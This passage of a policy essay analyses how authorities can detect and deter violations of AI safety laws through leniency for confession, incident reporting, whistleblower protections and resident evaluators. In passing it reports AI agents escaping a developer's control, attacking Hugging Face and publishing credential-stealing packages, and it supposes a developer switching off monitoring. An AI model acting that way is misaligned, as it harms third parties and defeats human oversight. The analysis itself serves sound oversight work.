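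As described earlier, *q* is the chance of noticing a violation multiplied by the chance of then proving it. For an arguably weak safeguard, the authority had a 50 percent chance of noticing and an 8 percent chance of proof, so *q* was 4 percent. An audit that noticed every weak safeguard would raise *q* only to 8 percent. If the framework set a numerical standard and the chance of proof rose to 80 percent, *q* would reach 40 percent without an audit.

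Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the approach a company has picked. They propose that auditors judge a company against the industry's best practices as well as the company's own policies. The report could embarrass a company whose vague promises fell short of what its competitors did. But it would establish a violation only if the law required developers to follow best practice.

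### A smaller penalty for confession

An authority can also make it worthwhile for violators to report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that it can do this without weakening deterrence. A company that has broken a rule and stays silent expects to pay *qF*. If the authority offers a reduced penalty *r* for confession, the company confesses when

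*r* ≤ *qF*.

If *r* equals *qF*, or is a dollar less, confession and silence both cost the company about *qF*. A company deciding whether to break the rule therefore weighs its gain against the same cost as before. But the authority now learns of the violation, so it can have the safeguard repaired and spend its inspectors' time on companies that have not confessed.

For the $20 billion company at the EU's ceiling, *qF* is $30 million when *q* is 5 percent, so the authority would have to offer a 95 percent discount on the $600 million fine to make confession worthwhile. A 50 percent discount would not be enough. But if the penalty for confessing were too low, say $5 million, a company that stood to gain $10 million would break the rule, confess and keep the difference. An authority that doesn't know *q* could easily set the penalty too high or too low.

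Confession also exposes a company to the other losses, *R*, which it would otherwise suffer only if caught. The condition becomes *r* + *R* ≤ *q*(*F* + *R*), or

*r* ≤ *qF* − (1 − *q*)*R*.

With other losses of $20 million, the company would confess only if the penalty were at most $11 million. With other losses above about $32 million, it wouldn't confess even if there were no penalty. An authority could reduce *R* by keeping confessions confidential, at least for a time, though customers and other developers would then learn less from them.

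Fines that rise with repetition can also discourage confession. As in the earlier example, a developer that expects to want to violate New York's law again next year loses about $91,000 in today's money if a first violation goes on its record. Staying silent costs it only about $54,500 on average, including the small chance that the violation goes on its record anyway. If confessed violations counted towards the higher fine, this developer would stay silent even if confession carried no penalty. A state that wants both rising fines and confessions should leave confessed violations off the record, or at least the first one.

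If companies can still get the small penalty by confessing after an investigation begins, they can wait to see whether the authority investigates them. The discount should therefore shrink once officials start asking questions.

### Confessions by cartels

The best evidence on leniency comes from price-fixing cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to keep prices high. In August 1993 the US Department of Justice began guaranteeing immunity from prosecution to the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied the cartels the department uncovered over a 20-year period spanning that change.

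Nobody knows how many cartels existed, just as nobody knows how many AI violations occur, so Miller looked at the timing of discoveries. If leniency makes detection more likely, discoveries should jump at once as existing cartels come to light. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because fewer cartels remain to be found. Miller found both patterns and estimated that the policy raised the detection rate by about 60 percent and reduced cartel formation by about as much.

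AI developers have less reason to confess than cartel members do. Each cartel member must worry that another will confess first and take the only immunity on offer, but a developer that has left a test out of a report has no accomplice at another company. The nearest substitute is an employee who might report the omission. If the authority has a 5 percent chance of detecting it alone, and each of five employees who know about it has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the total chance of detection is about 44 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.9⁵). If the fine for a detected omission is $1 million, the developer would then confess in exchange for any reduced penalty up to about $440,000, compared with $50,000 if it trusted every employee to keep quiet.

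### Incident reports and withheld answers

Duties to report incidents are weakened by their reliance on developers to report themselves, since a developer weighs the consequences of reporting against the chance that someone finds out. They also depend on how the law defines an incident. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, even though the AI Act may not have required it to. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects, which the attack did not damage.

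The European Commission reads the duty more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its reading doesn't bind the courts. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Doubt about the definition may partly explain this.

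Large developers send California summaries of their assessments of internal-use risk, but the state's rules let them choose which assessments to carry out. As the Institute for Law and AI points out, a developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. The institute's proposed amendments to SB 53 would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. They would also make a model's escape from a developer's controls or an autonomous cyberattack reportable even if no one is harmed. An outsider can confirm that such an event happened without having to judge whether "catastrophic risk" has risen.

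The institute also suggests rewarding developers for reporting. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Regulators could go further and create a safe harbour like aviation's, which protects the reporter from sanctions. A softer option is to treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and mostly monitor rather than punish them.

Kaplow and Shavell's condition implies that a safe harbour should exclude deliberate violations. Otherwise *r* would be zero for them, and a developer could break any rule without penalty by reporting it afterwards. The American aviation scheme waives penalties only for inadvertent violations. An AI safe harbour could likewise cover an agent's unexpected escape but not a decision to switch off the monitoring that would have caught it.

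Requests for information raise a similar choice. Suppose an honest answer would reveal a violation and cost the company *F*. If it withholds the answer, it has a chance *s* of being found out, and then pays *F* plus a further fine *W* for withholding. It answers honestly only if

*F* ≤ *s*(*F* + *W*).

When the two fines are equal, as the official text of the EU's Article 101 allows, *s* must be at least 50 percent. If the maximum for withholding were only a third as large, as in Christoph's account, *s* would have to be at least 75 percent. An authority can lower this threshold by being lenient with companies that answer truthfully. If the fines were equal and an honest answer halved the penalty for the violation, a 25 percent chance of being found out would be enough.

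The authority still needs an independent way to discover that an answer is incomplete. The institute recommends that California let its emergency services office compel records and testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

### Employees who report violations

An employee may know that a test happened even if no record of it reaches an auditor. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as ways for states to check one another's compliance. They consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, unlike monitoring devices on AI chips, which still have unsolved technical problems. Their main doubt is how well the programmes would work, which depends on how many people take part in a violation and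 how loyal they are.

A company can respond by telling fewer people. In the earlier example, telling two employees instead of five cut the chance that at least one would refuse to keep quiet from 67 to 36 percent. But secrecy also makes the problem harder to fix, because the team can't discuss an alarming result.

SB 53's whistleblower protections depend on an employee's role and what they report. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can safely report a violation of the law to a government agency if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. A court might interpret this category to include most people in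 information security or only a few members of a safety team.

Contractors and the staff of outside evaluators fall outside both groups. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the people best able to see a suspicious test result may have the least protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible.

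The protections are fairly strong for those they cover. Under the statute, as published on FindLaw, a covered employee need only show that a protected report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge deciding whether to order temporary relief must consider the chilling effect on colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in them.

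An internal channel helps honest managers learn about problems, but it also gives dishonest ones early warning. Employees can still go to the Attorney General, though many will try the internal channel first.

The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, 1 percent of the maximum fine for the violation that the employee might expose. The Institute for Law and AI expects the threat of a lawsuit by the employee to deter retaliation more than the fine does, since a successful employee could win damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, however, criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts that the law's many qualifications will make litigation long and expensive.

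Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* objects that the law in effect leaves it to individual employees to report newly discovered dangers, though they have much more to lose than the company does. Developers must publish an assessment of catastrophic risk for each model, but they need not report the details of a new danger until harm has occurred.

Protection from retaliation may not outweigh what employees stand to lose by reporting violations. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that in 82 percent of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The study also suggests that financial rewards encourage reporting. People who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers, which is often possible in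 healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Employees brought 41 percent of healthcare frauds to light, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and one based on its fines would be small. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects, but only in cases worth more than $1 million. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, so it would not qualify. Even without that threshold, the reward would be at most $300,000, which might not compensate a senior AI researcher for the loss of a career. The same percentages of a $600 million EU fine would be $60 million to $180 million. Rewards that large could attract weak claims, or tempt an employee to let a violation grow before reporting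 it. An authority could limit both problems by paying only for evidence that proves a violation and by paying less to people who delay.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an evaluation non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

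OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

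The researchers dispute this. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the working norms of the time and that colleagues are now afraid to speak. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

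Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared and which policy covered it. A company has to protect some information, such as model weights or customers' data, even from evaluators it has invited. But it could also use a broad confidentiality policy as a pretext for punishing unwelcome candour.

The dispute also exposes a gap in SB 53. The law protects covered employees who disclose information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people within the company, but not those who disclose it to an outside evaluator. If Korbak's account is correct, an employee could lose their job for being too open with the organisation investigating an incident and have no claim under this part of the law.

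The dismissals could make violations harder to detect even if OpenAI acted properly. Korbak and colleagues argue that employees can't know what is allowed if the company dismisses people for conduct that was normal a month earlier. If that uncertainty cut each employee's chance of refusing to hide a violation from 20 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of five would refuse would fall from 67 to 41 percent. A regulator could reduce the risk to individuals by routinely interviewing everyone who worked on a model, because an employee who answers an inspector's question stands out less than one who calls a hotline.

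### Evaluators who work inside the company

An evaluator working inside an AI company could see a test being cancelled or a safeguard being disabled, without waiting for a yearly audit or for an employee to report it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier developers. The proposal also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make the evaluators government employees, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If Congress passed it, most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

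OpenAI has promised to let third-party safety monitors into the company, and the three dismissed researchers urged it to keep that promise, according to ABC News. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement or decide what the monitors see. A law could guarantee access and make interference a violation, and the monitors would notice at once if the company cut off their access.

An evaluator who is at the company every day also hears things that aren't written down. Braithwaite saw managers of mines and nursing homes confide in inspectors they knew, and an engineer might confide in an evaluator they met at lunch. But a few people can't watch everything at a company that runs thousands of AI agents at once. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face, not its own staff, that it had lost control of its agents. Resident evaluators would need automatic alerts and complete logs, and the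 developer should not be able to edit either.

The greatest danger is capture. Resident evaluators depend on the company's staff for explanations, come to like them, and may hope for a better-paid job at the company. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for example, had teams of examiners based at large banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2009 report for the New York Fed on what had gone wrong, the finance professor David Beim described a culture of excessive deference. One employee recalled seeing capture set in within their first three weeks on the job.

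If an evaluator notices half of all hidden violations and reports 60 percent of those it notices to the authority, and the authority can prove every one reported, the detection probability is 30 percent. If the evaluator becomes friendly with the company and reports only 10 percent, the probability falls to 5 percent, no better than in the earlier examples without an evaluator. The public might even be worse off than without one, because the company could cite the evaluator's presence as evidence of good behavior.

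To keep its inspectors independent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each may be stationed at one nuclear plant. An AI authority could also rotate its evaluators, bar them for some years from joining companies they have evaluated, and have a second team repeat part of their work without warning, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. But so few people are qualified that strict rules on later employment could make the jobs hard to fill.

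Critics of Amodei's plan use the word "capture" in another sense. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Large developers can afford to host evaluators more easily than small ones. A legislature could reduce this advantage by paying for the evaluators and sending them only to the most capable developers, but those developers would still have a strong interest in how it wrote the rules.

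Resident evaluators would also make confession more attractive. With fines at the EU's ceiling and a 5 percent chance of detection, the $20 billion company would confess only if the penalty for confessing were at most $30 million. At a 30 percent chance, that limit would rise to $180 million, which is more than the $154 million the company could gain from a four-week head start.
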